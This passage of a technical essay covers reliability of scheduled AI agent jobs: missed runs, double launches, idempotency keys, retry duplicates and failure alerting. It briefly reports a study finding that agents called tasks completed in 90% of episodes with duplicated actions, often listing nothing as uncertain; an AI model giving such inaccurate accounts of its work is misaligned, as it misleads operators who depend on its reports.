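An agent on a single machine can use the same idea without Paxos. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes the scheduler in the company's Hermes agent. Before starting a run, Hermes moves the job's next run time forward and marks the run as pending in a single write. Moving the time forward first prevents a crash from making the same run start again at every restart. Hermes removes the mark when the run claims the job, just before side effects become possible. If the mark is still there after a crash, the run can't have had side effects such as sending an email, so Hermes restores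 it once. Hermes also checks each scheduled time against its list of completed runs before launching anything, and it logs a reason for every run it skips.

### Why Google prefers to skip

Sometimes the lookup can't show whether a run was launched, and the scheduler has to risk either skipping it or launching it twice. Google generally prefers to skip the run, which Davidovič describes as a choice to "fail closed". A job's owner can respond to a skipped run, for instance by starting it by hand, but can't take back a newsletter that was sent twice.

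This preference doesn't suit every job. A cleanup job that runs every five minutes can safely skip a run or repeat one. A monthly payroll job should not be skipped, as Davidovič points out, but repeating it could pay employees twice, so it needs a reliable lookup or a person who checks the bank before payday.

For jobs in between, the threshold from the previous section gives a more exact rule. Suppose a duplicate reminder costs the invoice company $4 in goodwill and a day's delay costs $1. Relaunching is worthwhile only if the probability that the lost run started is below 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. For the cleanup job, a duplicate costs almost nothing, so the scheduler should nearly always relaunch it.

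Google's argument also assumes that the owner finds out about the skipped run. Davidovič says owners can and should monitor their jobs. Without monitoring, a skipped run fails closed but silently.

### Common causes of a missed run

A sleeping laptop is probably the most ordinary cause of a missed run. Anthropic's desktop scheduler launches jobs only while the app is open and the computer is awake. A setting prevents the computer from sleeping when idle, but closing the lid still puts it to sleep. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* similarly tells users to keep the computer on and the app running if a task needs local files, and OpenAI's *Automations* adds that the project folder must be available on disk.

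A single unanswered permission prompt can make a job miss several runs. In Anthropic's desktop app, a run that reaches a prompt waits until someone opens the session and answers, and the scheduler skips new runs while the previous one is still in progress. A prompt that appears at 2:03 a.m. on Monday could therefore block Tuesday's and Wednesday's runs. Anthropic suggests starting each new task by hand once and choosing "always allow" for every prompt, but some tools require approval every time and will stall every run that calls them. In ChatGPT, a task may need approval to send a message or change outside data, and it then pauses until the user reviews it, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*.

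Usage limits can stop a job that works correctly. Anthropic's cloud tasks draw on the same allowance as the user's own sessions, so heavy use in the afternoon could leave too little for a 2 a.m. run. Anthropic then rejects further runs until the allowance resets, unless the account has paid credits turned on. Anthropic also caps GitHub events per hour and drops any above the cap.

Routine cleanup can also cause missed runs. Deleting or archiving a ChatGPT task's chat pauses the task. Anthropic's in-session scheduler, which repeats a prompt inside an open Claude Code session, runs each recurring task one last time seven days after its creation, then deletes it. This limits how long a forgotten task can keep running, but it also means the invoice job would stop after a week if it were set up this way.

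A job can still run, but at the wrong hour, when schedulers use different time zones. Anthropic's desktop and in-session schedulers read the cron expression `0 2 * * *` as 2 a.m. local time. The cloud scheduler reads it as 2 a.m. UTC, which in winter is 9 p.m. the previous evening in New York. If an operator there copied the expression from the desktop scheduler to the cloud one, the job might check for payments before the bank had posted them.

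A long outage can keep a scheduled job from starting again after the scheduler recovers. CronJob, the part of Kubernetes that starts jobs on a schedule, counts the runs missed since the last one. If it counts more than 100, it logs an error and doesn't start the job, according to Kubernetes' *CronJob*. A nightly job would take more than three months to miss that many runs, but a job that runs every minute would take less than two hours. Platform9's *Kubernetes CronJobs Failed with Error "too many missed start time (> 100)"* reproduces a log in which this message appeared 93,148 times in 10 days, about once every nine seconds. Setting a deadline for late starts avoids the problem because Kubernetes then counts only the runs missed within the deadline. For a job that runs every minute, a 200-second deadline limits the count to three.

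### Common causes of a double launch

Two schedulers may each have a copy of the same job, and neither can detect the other. Cortex Code, a desktop agent from the data company Snowflake, stores tasks separately on each machine, according to Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks*. A user who sets up the invoice job on a new laptop and leaves it running on the old one has two copies. Sharing a ChatGPT task also creates a second copy, in the recipient's account. If two people in the finance department schedule the invoice job, customers may get a reminder from each of them every night.

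A lock that only one scheduler can hold at a time prevents two schedulers from launching the same run, provided both use it. Hermes has such a lock, but the lock can cause missed runs instead. Nous Research warns that running two Hermes instances can delay or skip jobs.

Slow runs can overlap. If an hourly job takes 70 minutes, the next run starts before the first finishes. Kubernetes allows this by default. Its `Forbid` setting skips the new run, and `Replace` stops the old run and starts the new one. For a job with side effects, `Replace` is risky because it can stop an invoice job after 15 emails and start another run that has no record of them. Both settings apply only within one CronJob, so they don't help if someone has created the same job under two names.

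An operator can also cause a double launch by starting a job by hand. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, a manual run does not change the regular schedule, according to its *Manage automations*. If someone tests the invoice job at 1:50 a.m., the regular run still starts at 2:00.

Jobs triggered by events can receive several events for one piece of work. In Anthropic's cloud scheduler, two updates to the same pull request start two independent sessions. ChatGPT may instead group several events into one run. That avoids duplicates, but a prompt written for a single event might handle one and ignore the rest.

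### What current products do

The table compares the rules that Anthropic, OpenAI, OpenClaw and Kubernetes publish for recurring jobs. The OpenClaw entries also draw on its *How automations work*. "Not documented" means the product's scheduling guide contains no rule.

| Scheduler | Missed runs | Overlap | Expiry | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, cloud | Skips runs while the GitHub connection is down; no catch-up rule documented | Separate session for each GitHub event; not documented for schedules | Turns off after 72 hours without a GitHub connection | Run history, with a warning about the last run |
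| Claude Code, desktop | One catch-up run for the latest time missed in the past seven days; discards older ones | Skips the new run | Not documented | Notification when a catch-up run starts; history gives the reason for each skip |
| Claude Code, in-session | Runs once when a busy session becomes idle; no catch-up after the session closes | Waits for the current turn to end | Seven days, then one final run | Not documented for fixed schedules |
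| OpenClaw | Catches up by default; a setting skips missed runs | A request that reuses an active run's ID starts no second run | Turns a job off after repeated errors | Tells the owner when it turns a job off |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Not documented | Not documented; may group events | May pause inactive tasks | Push or email notifications; paused tasks appear on the Scheduled page |
| Kubernetes CronJob | One late run, unless it is past an optional deadline or more than 100 were missed | Allowed by default | Not documented | Records a run past its deadline as failed; logs an error after 100 missed runs |

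Where the table lists no published catch-up rule, an operator can't plan for an outage without first testing the scheduler by pausing a harmless job overnight. The desktop scheduler has the clearest rules in the table, but it depends on a laptop that someone may close.

Most of the notices are also seen only if someone looks for them. A run history that explains a skipped run is useful to an operator who already suspects a problem. OpenClaw, however, sends the owner a notice when a job is disabled. For the same reason, its developers chose to create new jobs already switched on once the user agrees to them, rather than require a later approval. If that approval never came, the job would stay off the default list and trigger no notifications, whereas a job that is switched on triggers them when it fails.

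### The invoice job after a three-day outage

Suppose the machine that runs the invoice job fails on Monday afternoon and comes back at 9 a.m. on Thursday. The job has missed its 2 a.m. runs on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The scheduler could skip all three and wait for Friday, run the job once now, or run it three times.

The best choice depends on whether the operator worded the prompt to cover every invoice that is overdue now or only those that fell due the day before. In the first case, the same 40 customers are on the list all week. In the second, there are 40 new invoices each day.

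| Policy | "Every invoice overdue now" | "Invoices that fell due yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | No emails until Friday, when all 40 customers get one | 120 customers never get a reminder |
| Run once | 40 emails on Thursday morning | 40 emails; 80 customers never get a reminder |
| Run all | 120 emails, three to each customer | 120 emails, one to each customer |

With the first wording, it is best to run the job once, and running all three is harmful. The second wording reaches everyone only if all three runs happen and the scheduler tells each one which date it stands for. If the agent uses the current date instead, all three runs search for Wednesday's invoices, so 40 customers get three emails each and the other 80 get none.

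None of the guides used for the first table describes a separate run for each missed time. A job with the second wording can therefore lose two days of invoices in a three-day outage, even if the scheduler catches up as documented. Claude Code's desktop scheduler and Snowflake's agent run a catch-up for only the most recent missed time, while webAI's *Scheduled Tasks* describes one for the oldest.

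A better prompt asks for invoices that have fallen due since the last successful run. The harness has to save the time of that run and supply it, because a fresh session doesn't remember it. One catch-up run on Thursday then finds all 120 invoices. If the scheduler skips the missed runs instead, Friday's run finds 160. Either number would exceed the limit of 60 emails a night suggested earlier, so the job would stop and ask someone, which is reasonable after three days offline.

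Running a job late can also be a bad idea. Anthropic warns that a task scheduled for 9 a.m. might run at 11 p.m. if the computer slept all day, and suggests adding a rule to the prompt, such as skipping the work after 5 p.m. That leaves the decision to the model, whereas in Kubernetes the operator sets the deadline in the schedule and ordinary code enforces it. With a limit of 12 hours, the invoice job could start at 9 a.m. on Thursday, seven hours late, but not at 11 p.m.

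Pausing a job may not cancel the runs it misses. If a Kubernetes CronJob has no starting deadline, resuming it starts the missed work immediately. Hermes also treats a run that came due during a pause as overdue. If an operator pauses the invoice job because of bad bank data, then resumes it just to look at its settings, the job may start sending emails. Changing the settings before resuming the job avoids this.

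### Comparing the declared schedule with the actual one

Catch-up rules don't help a job that isn't in the schedule. The unscheduled daily job in Wu's study was listed in the system's register of jobs, but the last step, adding a line to the crontab, depended on someone remembering to do it.

Two checks should have caught this. A preflight script checked whether the register and the crontab disagreed, but it searched for only one of the two possible warnings. The crontab installer ignored the error code from its own installation command. It then compared the number of entries using "less than" where it needed "equal to", so it showed a green check after the system had rejected the installation. Because the job never ran, it also left no log that could show an error.

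Wu's answer was a program that compares the jobs declared in the register with those actually in the crontab and reports any difference. Under the design, it would start by only raising alerts, then show the changes it would make, and make them automatically only after a week without differences.

In the automatic stage, a routine audit ran the program with changes enabled. Entries were written differently in the register and the crontab, so the program created duplicates on three occasions. A duplicate crontab line makes cron start the job twice, so a tool meant to prevent missed runs could now cause double ones. Wu then restricted the audit to showing proposed changes and adopted the rule that an audit "observes and never mutates".

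The rule seems right for jobs with side effects. A missing entry can usually wait until a person has read the proposed change, and that person may know that a colleague removed the job on purpose. The drawback is that the repair again depends on somebody acting. A tool that makes changes itself should at least read the schedule back afterward and confirm that each job appears exactly once.

For the invoice job, the declaration could list its name, time, time zone, account and owner. The program must look up each declared job in the scheduler to find jobs that were never installed, have expired or are switched off. It must also match each scheduled job to a declared one, which finds duplicates and forgotten copies on old laptops if the check covers every machine and account that could hold one. OpenClaw's ordinary list shows only enabled jobs, so the program needs the full list. If it can't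 read a schedule, it should record "unknown".

A correct schedule doesn't prove that the runs happened. The harness can check by listing the job's scheduled start times and counting the launches for each. A nightly invoice job, for example, should launch once on each of December's 31 nights. A night with no launch is a missed run, and a night with two is a double-fire.

This count needs both the scheduled time and the start time of each run, or a late run could count toward the wrong night. Kubernetes has attached the scheduled time to each job since version 1.32. The run history also has to last until someone checks it. OpenClaw keeps run history for seven days, and Kubernetes by default keeps only the last three successful jobs and the last failed one. An operator who checks once a month needs to copy these records elsewhere before they are deleted.

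## How retries duplicate actions, and how to prevent it

A job that launches exactly once can still send the same email twice if it retries a request. Suppose that at 2:03 a.m. the harness asks the mail service to send a reminder for invoice 1047, waits 30 seconds and gets no reply. The request may never have reached the service, and no email was sent. The service may have sent the email, but its reply was lost. Or the request may still be waiting in a queue, and the email will go out a minute later. The harness gets the same timeout in all three cases.

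Email had this problem long before AI agents. Partridge (1988), in *Duplicate messages and SMTP*, explained why some messages arrived several times. After sending a message, a mail program waits for the receiving program to confirm it. If the connection breaks after the receiver accepts the message but before the confirmation arrives, the sender has to assume delivery failed and sends the message again. Partridge thought this might be the second most common cause of duplicate messages on the internet. He advised receivers to confirm sooner and senders to wait at least five minutes for the confirmation, which makes such duplicates rarer but can't rule them out.

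### One email and three possible histories

The table gives the number of reminders the customer receives, depending on how the harness responds to the timeout.

| What happened to the first request | No retry | Immediate retry | Check the Sent folder, then retry if it's empty | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It ran, but the reply went missing | 1 | 2 | 1, or 2 if the folder is out of date | 1 |
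| It is still in flight | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Checking before a retry doesn't prevent a duplicate when the original request is slow. At 2:03:40 the harness looks in the Sent folder, finds nothing and sends the reminder again. At 2:04:30 the mail service processes the original request and sends a second copy.

An idempotency key is a label that the harness attaches to a request, such as one to send an email. The service carries out a request with a given key only once. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the earlier result without sending another email. The harness can then retry without knowing whether the first request succeeded.

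*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified if a key guarantees that it can't have a second effect, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later. An empty Sent folder doesn't prove that. A retry with neither a key nor proof may still avoid a duplicate, but only because the first request happened to fail. The first request must also carry the key, because the service can't match a retry to the original if the harness adds the key only when it retries.

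### What agents do after a timeout

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how agents handle this in a sandbox called Limbo, which simulates services for billing, email, social media posts, support tickets, databases and software deployment. The agents did tasks such as charging three customers and then notifying the finance team, and every instruction ended by asking for each action to happen exactly once. Li injected one of twelve faults into a chosen request, then compared the outcome with a ledger of every effect that had occurred. The 25,930 episodes covered nine models, running in a simple agent loop and in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI).

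When a reply was lost, the six frontier models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, almost always checked before retrying. They duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for two weaker models. But when the original request was still in progress, the frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes, with rates ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

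In 123 episodes an agent waited briefly, for at least a minute, before resending, and every one still ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these involved services where new records take a few minutes to appear. The agents counted that delay from the error, but the original request ran later, at a time they couldn't know, so its result wasn't yet visible when they checked.

Li also tested what happens when the network delivers one request twice. The frontier models ended up with duplicates in 74% of these episodes. A better model hardly helps, because the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check. Only a key on the original request can prevent the duplicate.

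The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. The invoice job's morning summary would therefore rarely mention a double reminder.

Duplicate rates varied little between harnesses, from 26% to 30%. The wording of the task mattered more. When Li removed the sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for requests still in flight. Adding that sentence to a job's prompt is easy, but it doesn't prevent most in-flight duplicates.

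These rates apply only after a fault has occurred. Li's services are simulated, so an operator can't use the results to estimate how often a real mail service leaves a request in flight after a timeout.

### Why checking is not enough

Li proves that no agent, however capable, can solve the in-flight problem by checking alone. Suppose a service takes no keys, and an agent always finishes its task within 10 minutes of a timeout, even if the first request never ran. To do that, the agent must resend the request within those 10 minutes.

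Now suppose the first request will run after a 15-minute delay, and new emails take 2 minutes to appear in the Sent folder. Until the agent resends, it sees the same timeout and empty folder as it would if the request had never run. It therefore resends here too, and the original also goes out at least five minutes later. The same argument works for any agent and any time limit *T*, as long as the original's delay is longer than *T* plus the lag in the check.

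To avoid this, the agent can leave some requests for a person to resolve, which means it won't always finish the task. Alternatively, the service can publish a limit on how long a request may stay in flight. The harness then waits for that limit plus the lag, checks once, and resends only if it finds nothing. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

Li's other proof shows that keys are sufficient. Suppose the service carries out each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The harness keeps resending the request with the same key until it gets a reply. The reply shows that the action happened, and the key ensures that it happened only once. This also prevents duplicates when the original request is slow or the network delivers a request twice, because every copy carries the same key.

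### Keys compared with waiting

Li's sandbox had eleven kinds of request that were unsafe to repeat, and only two of them accepted a key. Li then added key support to the other nine and reran the test with four models, including a weaker one. The table shows how often each fault led to a duplicate.

| Fault | Few requests accept keys | All unsafe requests accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
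| Server error, although the request ran | 21% | 6% |
| Timeout partway through a batch | 25% | 0% |
| Timeout, request still in flight | 61% | 9% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents used the keys in 98% of episodes with a fault, although nobody told them to. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". In 432 cases an agent resent an in-flight request with its original key, and none of these produced a duplicate.

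Li also tested having the harness wait before checking. When every slow request ran after 90 seconds, a two-minute wait got 99% of episodes right, slightly more than keys did, because agents sometimes misused the keys. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting five minutes got 67% right, and waiting an hour got 84% right, with an average episode lasting about 50 minutes. When the harness attached the keys itself, 94% of episodes came out right in an average of 1.5 minutes.

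An hour's delay matters less to a job running at 2 a.m. than to someone waiting at a screen. The job could check again at 5 a.m., which would have covered every delay in Li's test. But Li chose the maximum delay of two hours, and a real service may have a longer maximum or none.

### Building the key

For the invoice job, the harness can build the key from the job's purpose, the run's scheduled date and the invoice number, such as `invoice-reminder/2026-12-03/1047`. *Idempotency Keys*, from the documentation of the email service Resend, suggests a similar format, with the event type followed by the ID of the related record. The key should not include customers' email addresses, since Stripe's *Idempotent requests* warns against putting personal data in keys.

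The three parts keep the key the same when an action repeats by mistake and change it when a new reminder is due:

| Event | Job, date and invoice | Fingerprint of the email's text | New random key for each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness resends the identical email | Same key | Same key | New key, duplicate |
| Agent rewords the email | Same key | New key, duplicate | New key, duplicate |
| Scheduler launches the run twice | Same key | Usually a new key, duplicate | New key, duplicate |
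| Next night's reminder is due | New key | Possibly the same key, so no reminder | New key |

The rewording problem is specific to agents because an ordinary script sends the same text every time, while a model that starts again usually writes something slightly different. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point just before a payment it had already made to a simulated bank. In all 10 trials, the agent produced a new reference number and the bank paid twice. There were no duplicate payments in 10 trials without a restore.

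*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the request's content and a block of time. Its wrapper reuses the key when it retries a call, but a second run that writes a new email would get a new key. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) avoids this by having each tool list the fields that count toward the key. A tool for sending reminders could include the invoice number and leave out the email's text.

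The date in the key has to be the scheduled one. If a run due at 11:50 p.m. retries after midnight and uses the current date, it gets a new key, so the service won't recognize it as a repeat. Resend stores keys for 24 hours, so if the key had no date, the service would treat a reminder sent at 2:01 tonight as a repeat of one sent at 2:03 yesterday.

A date in the key also makes each day's reminder a separate action, so the key doesn't stop the triple reminders that a scheduler can cause by running every missed night. If the company wants to send at most one reminder a week, the key should contain the week instead of the date.

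The harness should also save the email's exact text before the first attempt. If a request has the same key as an earlier one but different text, Resend returns an error and sends nothing. That prevents a duplicate, but Resend explains the error by saying that retrying is useless unless the key or the content changes. An agent that follows this advice by changing the key will send the duplicate. The harness should instead resend the saved text with the saved key.

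It is safest to have ordinary code attach the key, so that the model never handles it. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key and asked it what to do after a timeout. Luna used the key in all 40 decisions. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the correct one in only 10 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models were right every time, so this may be a weakness of one model.

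### When a key stops working

Services keep idempotency keys for a limited time. Resend keeps them for 24 hours, while Nylas' email API keeps them for one hour, according to *Idempotent send requests*. If the invoice job's machine crashes at 2:03 a.m. and comes back at 9 a.m., a retry through Resend is still safe, but Nylas would treat it as a new email.

An operator therefore has to compare the key's lifetime with the longest possible gap between the first attempt and the last retry. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (Sharma, 2026) calculates this gap for systems that process a continuous stream of payments. The gap includes the time since the system last saved its progress, the length of the outage, the restart and the time it takes to clear the backlog. In one example, a 45-minute outage leads to a gap of about an hour and a half, which is well within a 24-hour lifetime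 but longer than the hour Nylas allows.

Sharma ran 16 of these cases with a real message system, killing the process partway through, and each produced the predicted fault. In matched runs where the payment provider never forgot a key, the second charges disappeared. Short tests are likely to miss this problem. Across 630 configurations that Sharma generated, a simulated five-minute outage exposed only 15% of the faults, and only a 12-hour one exposed them all. Those percentages depend on the configurations Sharma chose, but a test outage has to last as long as the longest one the operator expects.

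The harness can enforce the limit by saving the time of the first attempt and refusing to retry once the key may have expired. For payments, Stripe's *Advanced error handling* likewise recommends that after 24 hours without a result, the customer's software stop retrying with either the old key or a new one, and look up what happened.

Stripe also says to treat a 500 error, the general code for a server failure, as an unknown outcome, because the payment may have gone through. In the older version of Stripe's interface, retrying with the same key only returns the saved error. An agent can easily assume the payment failed and make it again. In Li's test, the frontier models duplicated the action after 8% of such misleading errors, and the two weaker models after 47%.

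A key may also protect only part of a system. Nylas doesn't pass keys on to Google, Microsoft or the other providers that deliver the email, so they can't recognize a repeat. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout system that requires a key in its ordinary web interface but leaves it optional in the version for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If an agent makes a purchase through MCP without a key and the request repeats, the customer may pay twice.

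### When the service takes no keys

Without keys, the harness needs its own ledger of intended actions, in a database that every copy of the job shares. For the invoice job it could work like this:

1. When the agent asks to send a reminder, the harness adds a row with the key, the address, the exact text and the status "planned". The database accepts only one row per key, so a second launch can't add the same reminder.
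2. The harness changes the status to "sending" and waits for the database to save it before contacting the mail service.
3. If the service confirms the email, the status becomes "sent". If the service clearly rejected the request before running it, the status becomes "not sent", and the harness can fix the problem and try again.
4. After a timeout, a server error or a crash, the status becomes "unknown", and the harness doesn't resend.
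5. The harness searches the mail log. If it finds the email, it changes the status to "sent". If it doesn't, the status stays "unknown" unless the service publishes a limit on in-flight time and that limit has passed.
6. A person decides what to do with any reminder that is still "unknown".

AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes a similar option for long-running programs on Amazon's cloud. It records the start of a step before running it (the "at most once" order), and after an interruption it raises an error instead of running the step again. This option isn't the default, and because it applies to each attempt separately, the programmer also has to turn off retries for that step.

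Many client libraries retry automatically without reporting it to the harness or the model. In Li's test, adding such retries cut the share of episodes that ended correctly from 72% to 50%, because every lost reply led to a duplicate action. Operators should turn off these retries for any request that has a side effect and no idempotency key.

A ledger is useful even when the service accepts keys. In an example from *Mnemosyne* (2026), an agent tries to charge a hotel deposit a second time by giving the payment provider a new key. The ledger rejects the second charge because it identifies each payment by the debt it settles.

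But a ledger can't prevent every duplicate that a key can. Li tested an ideal safeguard that could see every request in flight and block any unnecessary retry. It still handled only 87% of episodes correctly, because it couldn't stop the network from delivering a request twice to a service that didn't accept keys.

Agents ask for help more often when they have no way to check whether a request went through. In Li's test, frontier models asked a person after 87% of the faults that hit requests they couldn't look up. Across all the models compared, these requests had a duplicate rate of 13%, compared with about 30% for unsafe requests that could be looked up. When agents could check, they acted on the result even if it was out of date. Telling a model about a safeguard can also make it ask less often. When a harness told GPT-6 Sol that the harness would check before any retry, the model asked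 for help less, and the duplicate rate for in-flight requests rose from 50% to 71%. The harness should therefore tell the model that the outcome is unknown, without suggesting that the harness will resolve it.

The person needs the customer's name, the text, the time of the attempt and the result of each check. They can look at the mail server's queue or phone the customer, and a slow request will probably have gone out by morning. If they still don't know at 9 a.m. whether the reminder for invoice 1047 was sent, it's usually sensible not to resend it, since the customer will get another one tomorrow if they haven't paid. A missing salary payment can't wait, so someone should contact the bank before sending it again.

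### Santander's duplicated payments

Letting a job retry freely and reversing any duplicates later can be risky. On December 25, 2021, Santander's UK bank mistakenly repeated some 75,000 payments, totaling about £130 million. *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day* (Harty, 2021) reports that the original payments came from about 2,000 business customers and the duplicates from the bank's own reserves. The bank blamed a scheduling issue, which it has since fixed.

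Fixing the schedule didn't recover the money. *Santander sent £130m in accidental payments on Christmas Day* (Haine, 2021) reported that some of it had gone to accounts at rival banks such as HSBC, Barclays and NatWest. Santander had to work with those banks to get it back, and might have had to rely on the recipients' goodwill. Some of the payments were wages, and the recipients may well have spent the unexpected money over Christmas.

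The same thing could happen to an AI agent job that pays suppliers, though no agent was involved in this case. A key built from the paying customer, the payee and the due date would have been the same both times the schedule ran, so a payment system that checked such keys could have refused the second set of payments.

Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, which seems right, since the customer was without the money in the meantime. The refund is also a side effect and can time out like any other request. Unless the service refuses to refund the same charge twice, the refund needs its own key.

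## How a failure reaches a person who can act on it

When the harness marks a reminder "unknown", someone has to find out and decide what to do. Usually, the job or its scheduler sends an error alert. An alert can report an expired bank login, but not a laptop that was asleep at 2 a.m., because no code was running to send it. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* describes a scheduler that runs inside the agent's main process, the Gateway. If the Gateway is down, no job starts and the scheduler can't send an alert.

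A completion signal helps detect runs that never start or never finish. After each successful run, the harness sends a short message to a monitor, a separate program with a list of expected runs and a deadline for each. If the message hasn't arrived by the deadline, the monitor alerts the operator. This works whether the laptop was asleep, someone deleted the schedule or the session crashed, because the message is missing in each case.

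The signal has to name the run, for example "invoice reminders, December 3, 2 a.m." Otherwise a catch-up run that finishes late on Thursday could be counted as Friday's run. Naming the run also lets the monitor report a double launch when it receives two signals for the same run.

### When to send the signal

The harness should send the signal only after the outcome check has set the run's status to "succeeded" or "nothing to do". A signal sent when the agent exits shows only that the agent stopped running.

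| What happened to the 2 a.m. run | Error alert | Signal sent when the agent exits | Signal sent after the outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop was asleep | No alert | Missing, so the monitor raises an alarm | Missing, alarm |
| The session crashed halfway | Usually an alert | Missing, alarm | Missing, alarm |
| The agent had no mail tool and gave up | Often no alert | Arrives, no alarm | Missing, alarm |
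| The emails went out, but the mail log was unavailable | Often no alert | Arrives, no alarm | Missing, alarm |

It is easier to notify the monitor when the agent exits. OpenClaw, for example, can post a job's finished result to a web address, and an operator could set that address to the monitor's. According to *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for OpenClaw's August version, the run history now records separately whether a job ran, whether its result was delivered and whether the whole request was completed. These separate records are more informative than a single "succeeded", but the delivered result is still only the agent's own report.

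The outcome check can also be a separate scheduled job that doesn't use a model. According to OpenClaw's *Automations (cron)*, the scheduler can run an ordinary command and records an error if the command exits with a nonzero code. A script could compare the mail log with the expected list, send the completion signal if they match, and exit with an error if they don't.

Completion signals also suit jobs that contact people only when there is news. The job signals the monitor every night, so nobody gets a useless message, and the operator can still tell a night without news from a failed run.

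### Setting the deadline

The deadline has three parts:

deadline = scheduled time + longest normal start delay + a high percentile of run length

Suppose the invoice job is due at 2:00 a.m., the scheduler may start it up to 10 minutes late, and 99.9% of good runs take 45 minutes or less, including the outcome check. The deadline is then 2:55 a.m. One good run in 1,000 will miss it, which for a nightly job means one false alarm about every 2.7 years. Using the 99th percentile instead would cause three or four a year.

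The percentile matters more when one person looks after many jobs. Wu's system has about 40 jobs. If each ran once a day, 99th-percentile deadlines would produce a false alarm every two or three days, and 99.9th-percentile deadlines would produce one about every 25 days.

A new job doesn't have enough history for this, because even a rough estimate of the 99.9th percentile takes at least 1,000 runs, or nearly three years of nightly ones. An operator might use the longest run so far instead, but after *n* runs the chance that the next one is longer is 1/(*n* + 1), if run lengths follow a stable pattern. After 30 nights that is 1 in 31, or about one false alarm a month. Run lengths often aren't stable. The invoice job, for example, may have far more to do at the end of the month.

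The alarm can therefore wait as long as the delay does no harm. If nobody will look at the invoice job before 8 a.m., the deadline can be 7 a.m., which leaves four extra hours for slow runs and retries. An hourly job allows much less delay, because its alarm should arrive before the next run repeats the damage.

The monitor and the scheduler must also use the same calendar. OpenClaw skips local times that don't exist, so the invoice job would not run on the night each March when New York clocks jump from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. The monitor would correctly raise an alarm. Moving the job to 3:30 a.m. avoids the problem.

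### What an alert should contain

Wu's "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" alert reached the owner without its cause. For the invoice run in which the mail server stopped responding after 15 emails, a useful alert would contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Job and scheduled time | Invoice reminders, December 3, 2 a.m. |
| Original cause | Mail server stopped responding at 2:03 a.m.; its last message was "disk full" |
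| What the job did | Sent 15 reminders |
| What it did not do | Held 24 reminders |
| What is uncertain | Invoice 1047: request sent, no reply |
| Whether a rerun is safe | Yes, with the saved keys, until 2 a.m. on December 4; after that, check the mail log first |
| Owner | Maria in accounts; Tom if she has not replied by 10 a.m. |

The harness should write the alert instead of the model, and it can fill in most of the alert from its ledger of intended emails. The line about rerunning is easy to leave out but may matter most, because someone who finds a failed job at 8 a.m. will naturally press "run again", and without idempotency keys that could send 15 customers a second reminder.

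A run's scheduled time is more useful than the time of the alert. OpenClaw's chat alerts give the run's start time in the user's time zone, which is enough for most runs. But for a catch-up run at 9 a.m. on Thursday, the operator also needs to know which night's work it covers.

It is often unclear who is responsible for acting on a failure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), a report for the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops with more than 200 specialists and a review of 87 papers. It lists problems and open questions but doesn't recommend particular alarms. One workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear.

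For the invoice job, the owner must be able to pause the job, renew the bank login and decide about individual customers. If no single employee can do all of this, the alert should go to whoever can pause the job, since that limits the harm while someone finds the people who can do the rest. The alert also needs a backup recipient, because people go on vacation and leave the company. Sending it to a whole department is risky because each person may assume that a colleague is dealing with it.

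### Failure alerts in current schedulers

OpenClaw's defaults show how much an operator can miss without changing any settings:

| Event | Default behavior |
|---|---|
| A run fails | Alert after two failures in a row, if the job has somewhere to send it |
| The run succeeds but OpenClaw can't deliver the result | Alert after the first failure, by a different route if the operator has set one up |
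| The scheduler skips a run | No alert |
| A restart of the Gateway ends a run | No alert |
| The same failure continues | No new alert for the same cause; after ten failures in a row, OpenClaw turns the job off and sends a notice |

The alert threshold of two suits a job that runs every ten minutes. For a nightly job, it can delay the first alert by a day, so the operator should lower it to one. OpenClaw already filters out many brief problems by rerunning the job. If the model provider is overloaded or the network fails, it does so after 30 seconds, one minute and five minutes, and holds the alert until those attempts have failed too. These reruns are safe for the invoice job only if the emails carry idempotency keys or the harness keeps a ledger.

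OpenClaw doesn't send alerts for skipped runs by default, so a failure could go unnoticed for weeks. If a job uses a model on the company's own server, OpenClaw first checks whether the server responds. If it doesn't, OpenClaw records the run as "skipped" and tries again at a later scheduled time. With the server switched off, the job would skip every night without an alert, and it wouldn't turn itself off after ten nights because skips don't count as failures. An operator can turn on alerts for repeated skips and probably should. Whether or not those alerts are on, a missing completion signal would reveal the problem on the first night.

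Grouping repeated failures keeps one broken login from producing an alert every hour. But an owner who misses the first message may not get another until OpenClaw disables the job. The monitor can cover this gap by contacting the second person if nobody acknowledges the alarm by a set time.

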